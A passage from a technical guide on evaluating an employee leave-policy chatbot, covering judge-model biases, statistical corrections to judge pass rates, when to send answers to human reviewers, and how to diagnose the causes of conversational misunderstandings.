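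The judge for the university chatbot that answers questions about postponing exams did much worse. Farinas and colleagues gave the judge, GPT-5.4, the rubric, three scored examples and the policy passages that the assistant had retrieved. They wrote a reference answer for every question but do not list these answers among the judge's inputs. Weighted kappa between the judge and the human consensus was 0.40 on groundedness and only 0.14 on correctness. Kappa between human raters averaged 0.60 on correctness, so disagreement among people explains only part of the gap. The judge also gave higher correctness scores than people did, averaging 1.44 out of 2 compared with 1.24.

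The results are consistent with the information the judges had. The retrieved passages are enough to decide whether an answer has support, but they may lack the clause that makes it wrong. However, these studies can't isolate the effect of a reference because they differ in their questions, answers and judge models.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) examined that effect more directly in *No Free Labels* and found that a judge can agree well with people overall but still struggle on the questions it could not answer itself. Those are often the questions where an evaluator most needs help. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of 900 questions it can answer and 50% of 100 it can't. Its overall agreement is 90.5%, which hides the fact that its verdicts on the second group are no better than coin flips.

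Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the judge a correct reference written by a person. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B, when given better references, agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4o did when given model-generated ones. For the leave assistant, a personnel officer's time may therefore be better spent writing references than choosing a stronger judge.

A judge without a reference may also rely on old facts. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, describes a judge that prefers outdated COVID-19 advice because it lacks the newer guidelines. The leave assistant's judge therefore needs the current policy in its prompt, just as the assistant does.

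### Order, length, style and leniency

When a judge compares two answers, its choice may depend on which comes first. The standard remedy is to run the comparison twice with the order swapped. If the judge chooses whichever answer comes first both times, the evaluator can record a tie. Han, Titericz and colleagues used a similar method to score single answers. They put the answer before the reference in one prompt and after it in another, then averaged the scores.

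Judges can also favour long answers. A prompt printed in *TrustJudge* (2025) tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. Evaluators still have to test whether such an instruction works, for example by padding a reply with repetition and checking whether its score rises. Extra length doesn't always help, though, since Chae and colleagues' judge tended to reject correct answers that were more specific than a short official reply.

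A judge may prefer text in its own style. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that judges recognise and favour their own outputs, and later work linking this preference to how familiar the text is to the model. Removing the assistant's name therefore may not remove the bias. In a test by Farinas and colleagues, GPT-5.4 judged seven models, including itself, and ranked itself first. Two judges from other companies also ranked it first, and GPT-5.4's scores for itself did not stand out from theirs. But its lead over the next model was 0.067 points, less than the variation of about 0.08 that the researchers had measured in another test, so they could neither confirm nor rule out self-preference.

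Judges are often lenient when they score single answers without a reference. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), 12 judges scored each answer on its own, using pairs in which GPT-4 had already preferred one answer. Most scores were near the top of the scale, so many pairs tied. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and the same score in another 42.5%.

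The scores also changed when Girrbach and colleagues repeated the scoring with random sampling. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. To address this, the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. If a judge gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the result is 7 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.4, or 7.4. This method breaks many ties and gives the same result on every run, and it improved average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 points. It does not correct the leniency, since the judge may assign most of the probability to scores that are too high.

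An evaluator also cannot assume that every judge is lenient and subtract a fixed amount. Chae and colleagues' judge was too strict, and the size of the error can change with the assistant. When Farinas and colleagues replaced their assistant's compressed model with a full-precision version, the average correctness score given by people rose from 1.24 to 1.43. The judge's average rose only from 1.44 to 1.48, with the second figure averaged over three runs. The judge's agreement with people, measured by kappa, rose from 0.14 to 0.46. A university relying on this judge would have seen little reason to pay for the better version. The two versions also ran on different software, so the researchers could not attribute the change in quality to compression alone.

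### Consistency and screening without human ratings

A judge that gives an answer the same score every time can still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judge models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people also scored every answer. The models received a rubric but no reference answers.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
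| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so disagreement among the raters does not explain the judges' low correlations with them. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its own scores more reliably than Qwen2.5-7B but agreed less with the raters. Both judges are small, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so Tiwari's correlations are weak evidence about stronger judges. They do show that checking whether a judge repeats its verdicts can't replace comparing those verdicts with people's.

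Comparing several judges can reveal more than running one judge repeatedly. DeShong and colleagues designed a six-stage procedure for choosing judges before experts have rated anything. They tried it on a program that coaches dental hygiene students, using three local judges, which an institution can run on its own computers, and two hosted judges from commercial providers.

| Stage | What the evaluator checks |
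|---|---|
| 1. Define the measures | Whether a rubric can define each quality; exact checks go to ordinary code |
| 2. Audit the scores | Whether any are missing, off the scale, duplicated or all the same |
| 3. Compare the judges | Whether a local judge agrees with the hosted judges about as well as they agree with each other |
| 4. Test for favouritism | Whether a judge favours its own model family, or the family that wrote the training data, more than a control judge does |
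| 5. Test the decision | Whether the same assistant wins with different judges, and without truncated answers or suspect scores |
| 6. Ask experts | Whether a judge agrees with experts about as well as they agree with one another |

Two local judges passed stage 3 on six of the seven measures. The procedure also exposed faults that did not show in the average scores. One coaching model's answers had been cut off, and one hosted judge reported hallucinations that no other judge found. At stage 5, one of the two coaching models led in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and measure, but no measure showed a clear difference under the researchers' rule. The researchers therefore treat their choice of that model as tentative.

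These checks can rule out a judge whose scores are unusable or whose favouritism is large enough to detect, but they can't establish that a remaining judge is accurate. Passing stage 3 means only that the data did not show a difference, which is more likely with a small sample. Judges can also agree because they share an error, as DeShong and colleagues acknowledge, and a judge that disagrees with the others may be the only one that is right. If four judges received only the employee's last message and a fifth received the whole conversation, the fifth would be the outlier when it correctly rejected the reply about annual leave. Only stage 6 could settle this, and the researchers proposed it but did not carry it out.

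### Correcting the share of answers that pass

An evaluator who has measured a judge's errors can correct the overall result for them. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations don't model these errors and instead either treat the judge's verdicts as true or apply informal remedies, such as combining several prompts.

Suppose a judge accepts 97% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, and it passes 80% of the leave assistant's answers. (All the figures from here to the discussion of escalation are constructed unless a source is named.) Let θ be the true share of correct answers, *q*₁ the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and *q*₀ the share of incorrect answers it rejects. The share that pass, *p*, consists of correct answers it accepts and incorrect answers it fails to reject:

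*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) = (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.40/0.57 ≈ 0.70

The true rate is about 70%, ten points below the judge's figure. As a check, of 1,000 answers, about 702 are correct, and the judge passes 681 of those plus 119 of the 298 incorrect ones, for a total of 800. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judge models, with *q*₀ and *q*₁ estimated from answers that people have rated.

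The denominator, often written *J*, measures how well the judge separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts both kinds equally often. Because the formula divides by *J*, an error in the numerator shifts the estimate more as the judge gets worse. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 80% of incorrect ones, *J* is 0.1, and an error of one percentage point in the pass rate shifts the estimate by ten percentage points.

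The correction can also make a comparison between two assistants less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for both when the judge's actual rates differ. Suppose assistants A and B are each right 70% of the time, but B's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge accepts 60% of them and only 40% of A's. The judge passes about 80% of A's answers and 86% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 70% for A and about 81% for B, which widens B's false lead from 6 points to more than 10.

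People should therefore rate a sample of answers from each assistant. If the judge handles some types of question better than others, they should also rate a sample from each type. For example, an evaluator could estimate the judge's error rates separately for questions about annual leave and parental leave, then average the corrected results, weighted by how often employees ask each type.

### Prediction-powered inference

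Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need the two error rates. The evaluator runs the judge on all the answers and has people rate a random sample of them. The estimate is the judge's overall average plus the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the sample:

estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human verdict − judge verdict) on the sample

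Each verdict counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers, and people rate 200 of these at random. The sample gives four counts:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 136 | 4 | 140 |
| People fail | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

People pass 20 fewer of the 200 sampled answers than the judge does, so the average difference is −20/200, or −0.10. The estimate is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, or 70%. If the judge had instead passed 82% of the sample but 80% of all the answers, that would suggest the sample was slightly easier than the rest. If people's verdicts stayed the same, the average difference would be −0.12 and the estimate would fall to 68%.

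The human ratings alone also give 70%, because people passed 140 of the 200. Adding the judge makes the estimate more precise. The next table gives the usual approximate 95% margins for these data.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | 0.8 points |
| Human ratings alone | 70% | 6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 70% | 7.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70% | 5.1 points |

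The judge alone has the smallest margin, but its estimate is wrong because a larger sample doesn't remove its bias. The Rogan–Gladen correction does slightly worse here than ignoring the judge, because it relies on an error rate estimated from only 60 incorrect answers and then divides by *J*. People would have to rate about 315 answers to get a margin of 5.1 points without the judge, so prediction-powered inference saves about 115 ratings.

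The methods also need different samples. Prediction-powered inference requires a random sample of the answers under evaluation, or weights that correct for uneven sampling. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use a validation set with extra wrong answers, or one from an earlier month, if the judge's error rates haven't changed. Neither method corrects the raters' mistakes.

### Why the same judge becomes less useful

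As an assistant improves, a larger share of the judge's rejections are mistaken, even if the judge's error rates stay the same, because there are fewer wrong answers to catch and the judge still rejects some correct ones. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The judge described above rejects 60% of these, or 180, and 3% of the 700 correct ones, or 21, so about 90% of its 201 rejections are real errors. If only 20 answers are wrong, it rejects 12 of them and about 29 of the 980 correct ones, so only 29% of its rejections are real errors. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when GPT-5.2 judged newer models' translations into Lean.

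Small mistakes in the judge's measured error rates also matter more. In the second case, the judge passes about 95.9% of the answers, and the true error rate is 2%. If the evaluator believes that the judge accepts 98% of correct answers when it actually accepts 97%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an error rate of 3.7%. With an estimate of 96%, it gives about 0.3%. A validation set would need thousands of correct answers to measure this acceptance rate precisely enough.

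Prediction-powered inference can be less precise than human ratings alone. If 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong, the judge and an accurate rater disagree on about 37, which is more than the number of wrong answers. The difference between their verdicts has almost twice the variance of the human verdicts. The evaluator can prevent this loss of precision by giving the judge less weight. With the best weight and a very large number of judged answers, the share of human ratings saved equals the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For this judge, that share is about 42% when 300 answers in 1,000 are wrong, but only 16% when 20 are.

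A better judge would further reduce the number of human labels needed, but there may not be one when the assistant uses one of the best models available. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve that number. In the case with 20 errors, suppose the judge also makes 20 mistakes in 1,000. It is most useful if it catches all 20 wrong answers and its own mistakes are all rejections of correct ones. Half of its rejections are then false, and it reduces the number of labels by at most about 49%, close to the proven limit.

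Dorner and colleagues' experiments found savings even smaller than the limit allows. The limit does not apply when the judge is more accurate than the assistant, which is one reason to give the judge a human-written reference. A small model with the right reference can be more accurate on a question than a much stronger assistant without it. But if someone has to write a new reference for every question, the writing takes up much of the work saved on rating. The company saves more work when it can reuse the same references each time it updates the assistant.

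### When to send an answer to a person

An evaluator who wants to find individual errors, not just estimate their number, needs people to check both the answers the judge rejected and a random sample of those it passed. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, people who check all 201 rejections find 180 errors, but another 120 remain among the 799 answers that passed. If only 20 are wrong, they find 12 by checking about 41 rejections, and 8 remain among the other 959. Checking the rejections is worthwhile in both cases, even though most of them are mistaken in the second.

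The judge's confidence may help to select further answers. In Dang and colleagues' adaptive method, the judge attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each step of its reasoning, and a program multiplies them:

*C* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ

The program sends the answer to a person if *C* is below a threshold. One question was what type of coins were in a treasure. The reference answer specified 2,584 silver coins and their dates, while the chatbot said only that there were silver coins. The judge gave 0.7 to the step about the material, and 0.5 and 0.3 to the steps about the missing details. The product of these scores is 0.105, well below a threshold of 0.4. The human annotators had also disagreed about whether the short answer was enough.

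With that threshold and up to five steps, GPT-4o-mini's confidence scores flagged over 90% of its wrong labels, and less than 30% of the answers were sent to people. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same settings flagged only about 60% of the wrong labels and sent about 45% of the answers to people. The threshold penalises longer reasoning because the confidence scores for each step are multiplied. Three steps at 0.83 each give 0.57, but five give 0.39, so the five-step answer goes to a person even though the score at each step is the same. Dang and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand. A company should choose its own on the validation set and test it on the held-back answers.

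A judge's stated confidence can also be useless for finding its errors. In Lail's experiment with three-sided dice, the judge had to predict 100 rolls of each die from a written description. Its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the die's bias, and 15 when the description was detailed enough for almost perfect predictions. Sending the least confident predictions to a person worked no better than choosing predictions at random. This doesn't conflict with the result from Dang and colleagues, who multiplied several confidence figures for answers with a reference, whereas Lail's judge gave one overall figure for an unusual task. Because the results differ, an evaluator has to check whether low confidence goes with errors before relying on it.

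Some answers should go to a person whatever the judge's confidence:

- The judge lacks a current policy or a reference, and the question needs one.
- Its verdict changes when the evaluator swaps the order of the material or repeats the prompt.
- The question belongs to a type on which the judge did badly in validation.
- A wrong answer could do serious harm, such as causing an employee to miss a deadline for parental leave.

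The person who checks an answer should record their own verdict before reading the judge model's, because even the experts in Hwang and colleagues' study sometimes adopted a model's verdict.

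## Finding the source of a misunderstanding

Once people have confirmed that an answer is wrong, a developer still has to find out why, because many different faults can lead to that verdict. The table lists seven that could explain why "Yes, up to five days, until 31 March" was judged wrong.

| Fault | What happened | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | The employee wrote "my leave", which fits two types of leave | How the assistant handles unclear questions |
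| Earlier turn ignored | The assistant received the messages about parental leave but did not use them | The model or its instructions |
| Wrong document | The search returned only the clause on annual leave | The search |
| Outdated policy | The assistant used an old policy that let employees carry over any leave | The document store |
| Faulty inference | The assistant had both clauses and applied the wrong one | The model |
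| Unclear phrasing | The reply described annual leave but left out the word "annual" | The instructions for writing replies |
| Rater's error | The employee had moved on to annual leave, and the rater missed it | The rating |

The reply is the same in all seven cases, so nobody can tell them apart by reading it. A developer who guesses may spend weeks improving the search when the assistant already had the right document.

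### Grounding and repair

In research on conversation, grounding is how speakers establish that they have understood each other. This is separate from grounding in the sense of whether documents support an answer. Abbaschian (2026) summarises the main accounts in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*.

The psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues describe common ground as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and know they share. Listeners only have to understand each contribution well enough for the purpose at hand. Speakers build common ground through acknowledgements and clarifications, but they readily take silence for agreement. If the expectant employee replies "Thanks" to an answer about the wrong type of leave, the exchange still looks successful.

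Clark also distinguished four levels of understanding. A listener attends to the speaker, identifies the words, recognises what the speaker means by them, and considers what the speaker is proposing. Each level depends on the ones below it, so success at one level is evidence of success at the lower ones. The assistant's reply is about carrying days over, which is good evidence that the message arrived intact. The fault must lie in how the assistant interpreted the question or in what it did afterwards.

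A repair is a turn that exposes or corrects a misunderstanding. Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks classified repairs in 1977 by who starts the repair and who completes it. An employee who types "Can I carry my leave over? Parental leave, I mean" starts and completes the repair. If the assistant asks "Which type of leave?" and the employee answers, the assistant starts the repair and the employee completes it. The researchers found that people generally prefer to correct themselves.

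In later work, Schegloff found that people organise repair in much the same way whatever the type of trouble. The employee might type "No, I meant parental leave" whether the assistant had misread the question or had searched the wrong document. This correction shows what the employee wanted, but the developer still doesn't know what went wrong.

A lack of corrections is also weak evidence of understanding. Abbaschian cites a survey of twelve languages in which people started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. But in an experiment by Corti and Gillespie, people started repairs less often when they talked through a text interface, and less often still when they knew an artificial agent had produced the words. Employees may therefore leave many of an assistant's misunderstandings uncorrected.

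### Repair in chat logs

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked for grounding and repair in records of real use. They analysed 55,344 conversations with OpenAI models from a public collection called WildChat and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they used 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant. They distinguished three ways in which users respond to a failure:

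- reformulation: the user asks for the same thing in other words;
- repair: the user directly corrects the assistant;
- restart: the user opens a new session within 30 minutes with a corrected or reworded version of the request.

Reformulations and repairs made up about 23% of users' messages to the models and 7% of their messages to human assistants. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions were restarts. In WildChat, the probability that a user's message addressed a failure rose from 0.12 at first to 0.30 if the previous message had also addressed one. This doesn't necessarily mean that one failure causes the next, since a difficult request can go wrong at every turn.

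The paper's best-known result is that models are three times less likely than people to start a clarification. The people in this comparison are users, who clarified in 6% of their turns, while models did so in 2%. Users and assistants have different jobs, so the more relevant comparison is with the human assistants in MultiWOZ, who also clarified in 2% of their turns. MultiWOZ's tasks were different and may have required fewer clarifications, but the figures still don't show that a person in the model's place would have asked more often.

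The models differed more clearly from human assistants in how much they wrote. They gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. A long answer can cover several readings of a question, but the user then has to work out which part applies.

GPT-4o-mini assigned all these labels. Shaikh and colleagues checked its labels against the ones people gave to 108 messages. The people agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.71. Only seven of those messages were clarifications, so the accuracy of the 2% and 6% figures is uncertain.

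The researchers also built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests, some of which call for a clarification or a follow-up question. Seven models, all now old, asked the right kind of question in only about 2% of the cases that called for one. They correctly asked no question in 96% of the others. But another model had chosen the requests by predicting how users would continue, and its predictions were only moderately better than chance, so some requests labelled as needing a question may not have needed one.

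### Eleven mechanisms of misunderstanding

Abbaschian's own contribution is a taxonomy that combines research from nine fields, including linguistics, psychology and engineering. It defines a misunderstanding as a material difference between the meaning a speaker wanted to communicate, *M*, and the meaning the listener reconstructed, *M̂*:

*d*(*M*, *M̂*) ≥ *τ*

Here *d* measures the difference, and the threshold *τ* is the smallest difference that would change what the listener does or concludes, whether or not anyone notices it. Abbaschian has not specified how to compute *d*, so the formula states the concept, but evaluators cannot use it as a test.

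The taxonomy places eleven mechanisms at eight points in communication. Eight of the mechanisms usually create a misunderstanding, two usually make an existing one worse, and one determines whether anyone notices and repairs it. The examples in the table are invented.

| Point in communication | Mechanism | Usual role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming an intention | Intent underspecification | Creates | An employee asks about "leave options" before deciding what they need to know |
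| Estimating what is shared | Common-ground overestimation | Creates | The employee assumes that the assistant has last week's conversation |
| Estimating what is shared | Perspective-taking failure | Creates | The assistant has the earlier messages but answers as it would a typical employee |
| Choosing words | Encoding ambiguity | Creates | "Next Friday" fits two dates, and the assistant books the wrong one |
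| Using a medium | Channel and medium distortion | Worsens | The chat window hides earlier messages, so the employee overlooks the mix-up |
| Settling references and assumptions | Referential misalignment | Creates | The employee uses "my leave" for parental leave, and the assistant takes it as annual leave |
| Settling references and assumptions | Presupposition mismatch | Creates | The employee asks when to use the parental leave they carry over, but none carries over |
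| Drawing inferences | Pragmatic inference failure | Creates | "I'm due in May" hints at a need for leave, but the assistant only offers congratulations |
| Drawing inferences | Illocutionary force mismatch | Creates | "Can you cancel my leave?" is a request, but the assistant treats it as a question about its abilities |
| Judging motives | Attributional distortion | Worsens | The employee takes a short reply as a sign of indifference and stops asking |
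| Checking and correcting | Repair failure | Blocks detection | Neither side checks which leave the question concerns |

For assistants, one of the most useful distinctions is between lacking information about the user and failing to use it. In an experiment that Abbaschian uses as an example, a person is told to move "the tape". The speaker means a cassette, but the listener reaches for a roll of sticky tape, even though the listener can tell that the speaker can't see it. This is a failure of perspective-taking, because the listener has the relevant information but doesn't apply it. An assistant that received the messages about parental leave but didn't use them has made the same kind of mistake. If the software never passed those messages to the assistant, a better model would not help.

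The boundaries between other mechanisms are less clear. In one documented case, a mother asks Claire to "switch that off", meaning the television, and Claire thinks she means the oven alarm. In another, a pilot at Tenerife airport in 1977 reported being "at takeoff", meaning that the plane had begun its run. The controller thought the plane was waiting, and 583 people died in the collision that followed. Abbaschian classifies the first case as referential misalignment and the second as encoding ambiguity. But the mother's "that" was ambiguous too, and the taxonomy's coding manual lists an unclear pronoun as a sign of encoding ambiguity. The leave exchange fits referential misalignment, encoding ambiguity and perspective-taking failure about equally well.

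The taxonomy is a conceptual synthesis, and its nine analysed cases illustrate it but do not validate it. Three are documented and six are constructed or stylised. Abbaschian chose the cases to cover the mechanisms and coded all nine alone, so they don't show how often each mechanism occurs or whether two coders would agree.

The taxonomy also leaves out some faults that aren't misunderstandings but that a company still needs to find. For example, an assistant might understand an employee's question perfectly but consult last year's policy.

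### Error types from chatbot conversations

Other taxonomies start from the errors that chatbots make. Abbaschian reports that Higashinaka and colleagues (2021) combined a scheme derived from theory with one derived from data. The combined scheme has 17 error types at four levels: the utterance itself, its relation to the user's last message, its relation to the wider context, and social norms. They then had several annotators label the same material and compared the annotators' weighted agreement with agreement under each of the original schemes. Abbaschian proposes the same test for the eleven mechanisms.

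A taxonomy of this kind describes what is wrong with a reply, which annotators can often judge from the conversation alone. Most of the mechanisms explain how the error came about, which may not be clear from the conversation. Two annotators could therefore agree that the leave reply fails to answer the question without knowing whether the assistant ignored a message or retrieved the wrong clause.

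A user's request can also cause a misunderstanding. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) divide such requests into ambiguous and unsupported ones. A request is ambiguous if it contains an unclear pronoun, has several reasonable readings or contradicts itself. It is unsupported if it concerns an action, option or subject that the assistant cannot handle. For example, an employee's request that the leave assistant approve a holiday is clear, but rewording it won't help because the assistant cannot approve holidays.

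### Questions that take something false for granted

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "When do I have to use the parental leave I carried over?" presupposes that the employee carried some over. If they didn't, and the assistant answers "By 31 March", it confirms their mistake.

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, designed an experiment that separates missing knowledge from a failure to correct the user. They took 38 political claims on which German parties had stated their positions, and asked about four parties in German. For each fact, they used three types of question:

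- a direct question to which the correct answer is yes;
- a direct question to which the correct answer is no;
- a loaded question that presupposes the opposite of the fact.

The AfD party, for example, favours permanent border controls between EU states. The direct question was whether this was true. The loaded question was whether voters resented the fact that the party did not favour such controls. Llama 3 8B answered the loaded question by saying that many voters were angry about it, and so accepted the question's false premise.

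The researchers asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 882 loaded questions and 294 direct questions, putting every question to each model three times. Seven annotators judged whether the replies to the loaded questions rejected the false claim, accepted it or left the matter unclear. Their agreement was high (Fleiss' kappa of 0.82). The models had significant difficulty rejecting users' false beliefs.

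A company can build similar pairs from its policy. If the assistant correctly answers "Does parental leave carry over?" but accepts the loaded question, it can produce the fact but doesn't use it to correct the employee. If it gets both wrong, the developer should check the assistant's documents first. An assistant that lacks the fact should still say it can't confirm the assumption. Lachenmaier and colleagues counted such replies as rejections of the assumption.

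### Information spread over several turns

Sometimes users reveal what they need one piece at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects 15 models on 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, school mathematics and summarising. They split each instruction into pieces. A mathematics problem, for instance, became a general question followed by the separate facts needed to solve it. A language model then played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The models' scores were on average 39% lower than when they received the whole instruction at once.

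The experiment is also a good example of how to diagnose a problem by changing one factor. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, all at once | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces, listed in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
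| One piece per turn, then all the pieces restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Dividing the instruction also changed its wording, but this did not cause the drop, because models did almost as well with the reworded pieces as with the original when the pieces arrived together (second row). Restating all the pieces in a final message recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss. That message contained the same pieces as in the second row, so the remaining gap of 14 points must come from the earlier turns. Laban and colleagues found that models often attempt an answer too soon, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on that attempt.

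In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop in a newer model, GPT-5.2, from 92.7 to 48.5. They dispute the explanation, attributing the drop to a gap between how users express themselves and how models interpret them. Adding a memory system that retrieved earlier facts raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5, while having a second model rewrite the conversation as one explicit request raised it to 73.9. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had the facts but could not determine how the user wanted them applied.

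The memory result is good evidence against simple forgetting. But the rewriting both made the request explicit and removed the assistant's earlier answers, because the assistant received the rewritten request in place of the conversation. One of the rewriting rules was also to ignore those answers. The improvement is therefore also consistent with Laban and colleagues' view that models rely too much on their first attempts. Adding the rewritten request to the end of the full conversation would help separate the two explanations.

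Both studies used simulated users who supplied new facts but did not correct the model's wrong assumptions. A real employee might have objected sooner.

### A diagnostic procedure

A developer can apply the same method to a single failure. It helps to read the logs first, since they may show directly that the search returned the wrong clause or that the software cut off the earlier messages. The tests then have four steps:

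1. Save the conversation, the documents and the model version, and run the case ten times without changes.
2. Ask fresh raters, who have seen neither the reply nor the verdict, to write down what the user was asking. Then have them judge the reply against the current policy.
3. Change one thing, leave everything else as it was, and run the case ten more times. Restore the original before trying the next change.
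4. If no single change works, try combinations.

Repetition matters because a model's answers vary. Laban and colleagues found that when information arrived over several turns, the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction averaged about 50 points. With randomness in word choice set as low as possible, the gap was still around 30 points.

Suppose an assistant gets a question wrong 60% of the time. If a developer tries a change that has no effect and tests it once, it will still seem to work 40% of the time. If the developer tests four such changes once each, at least one will seem to work about 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴).

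The second step can reveal that the original rater was wrong. It also shows how ambiguous the question is. If the fresh raters all write "whether parental leave carries over", the meaning was clear from the conversation, and the assistant should have understood it. If they write different things, the question may have no single correct reading, and perhaps the assistant should have asked what the user meant.

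The table lists four changes for the third step. A successful change suggests a fault, but each also has another possible explanation.

| Change | What success suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "my leave" with "my parental leave" | The assistant had misread the wording | The new words led the search to a better document |
| Supply the current clause on parental leave | The search or the stored policy was at fault | The clause made it clearer which leave the question concerned |
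| Restate earlier facts in the last message | The assistant had not used an earlier turn | The restatement also made the wording clearer |
| Remove the earlier turns and ask a self-contained question | Something in those turns had misled the assistant | The question was also clearer than before |

If the developer deletes the earlier turns and leaves "Can I carry my leave over?" unchanged, nobody can tell that the employee means parental leave. The developer therefore has to make the question self-contained too. Since this changes both the question and the history, the developer should compare the result with a run that uses the clearer question and keeps the earlier turns.

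### One hundred constructed failures

Suppose raters have marked 100 of the leave assistant's replies as wrong. The company runs each case ten times and treats a failure as persistent if at least eight of the ten replies are wrong. Twelve cases fail less often than that. They still affect employees, but diagnosing them takes many more runs. In another eight cases, new raters find that the reply was correct and the original rater had misread the question.

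The company tests the remaining 80 with one change at a time, using clear wording, the correct document, or a restatement of earlier facts. It counts a change as successful if at least nine of ten replies are then correct.

| Changes that worked when tried alone | Failures |
|---|---|
| Clear wording only | 18 |
| Correct document only | 22 |
| Restated facts only | 12 |
| Clear wording and restated facts, each alone | 10 |
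| Clear wording and correct document, each alone | 4 |
| Correct document and restated facts, each alone | 2 |
| All three, each alone | 2 |
| None | 10 |
| Total | 80 |

Clear wording worked in 34 cases, the correct document in 30 and restated facts in 26. These figures add up to 90, but only 70 failures responded to at least one of these changes on its own, because 18 responded to more than one. The company would therefore be wrong to report the figures as shares of a total. They also overstate what each further fix would add. For example, clear wording also worked in 12 of the 26 cases where restating facts worked, so restating facts would add only 14 cases to those fixed by clear wording.

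The company then examines the ten cases that no single change fixed. Five need both clear wording and the correct document, because the assistant had misread the question and the stored policy was out of date. Two are fixed only when the company removes the earlier turns and asks a self-contained question. In another two, the assistant still miscalculates the number of days even with all these changes, which suggests faulty inference. The last reply has the right content, but new readers misunderstand it until someone rewrites it.

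### Why one successful change does not prove a single cause

In the original leave exchange, naming parental leave in the last message might restore the correct answer, and so might telling the assistant to check the earlier messages. Both changes would address a real cause. The reply went wrong because the wording was ambiguous and the assistant did not use the context that clarified it, so removing either condition is enough to prevent the error.

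Abbaschian's rule is that the primary mechanism is the one whose removal would have prevented the misunderstanding, and that there is normally exactly one. The rule doesn't identify a single mechanism in the 18 cases that responded to more than one change. In those cases, the company can choose a mechanism by considering what it can change. It can't make employees write more clearly, but it can improve how the assistant uses earlier messages or have it ask which type of leave they mean.

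Rewording a question can also correct the answer indirectly, by changing which documents the assistant retrieves. The words "parental leave" may improve the search, so a correct answer to the clearer question could hide a fault in retrieval. The developer can check by asking the clearer question while keeping the original documents fixed. If the answer is wrong again, the clearer wording had helped because it led the assistant to retrieve a different document.

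A change that fails to fix a misunderstanding does not rule out the suspected cause. In the five cases with two faults, clear wording alone was not enough, although the wording was part of the problem.

### What the model's own explanation is worth

A developer can also ask the assistant why it gave the wrong answer. It may reply that it took "my leave" to mean annual leave. That is a reasonable hypothesis but, like a judge model's reasons, it may not reflect what produced the answer. The assistant could give the same explanation if the search had returned the wrong clause. The developer should use the explanation to choose which change to try first, and trust it only as far as the results support it. A log of the retrieved documents is much better evidence because it records what the software did.

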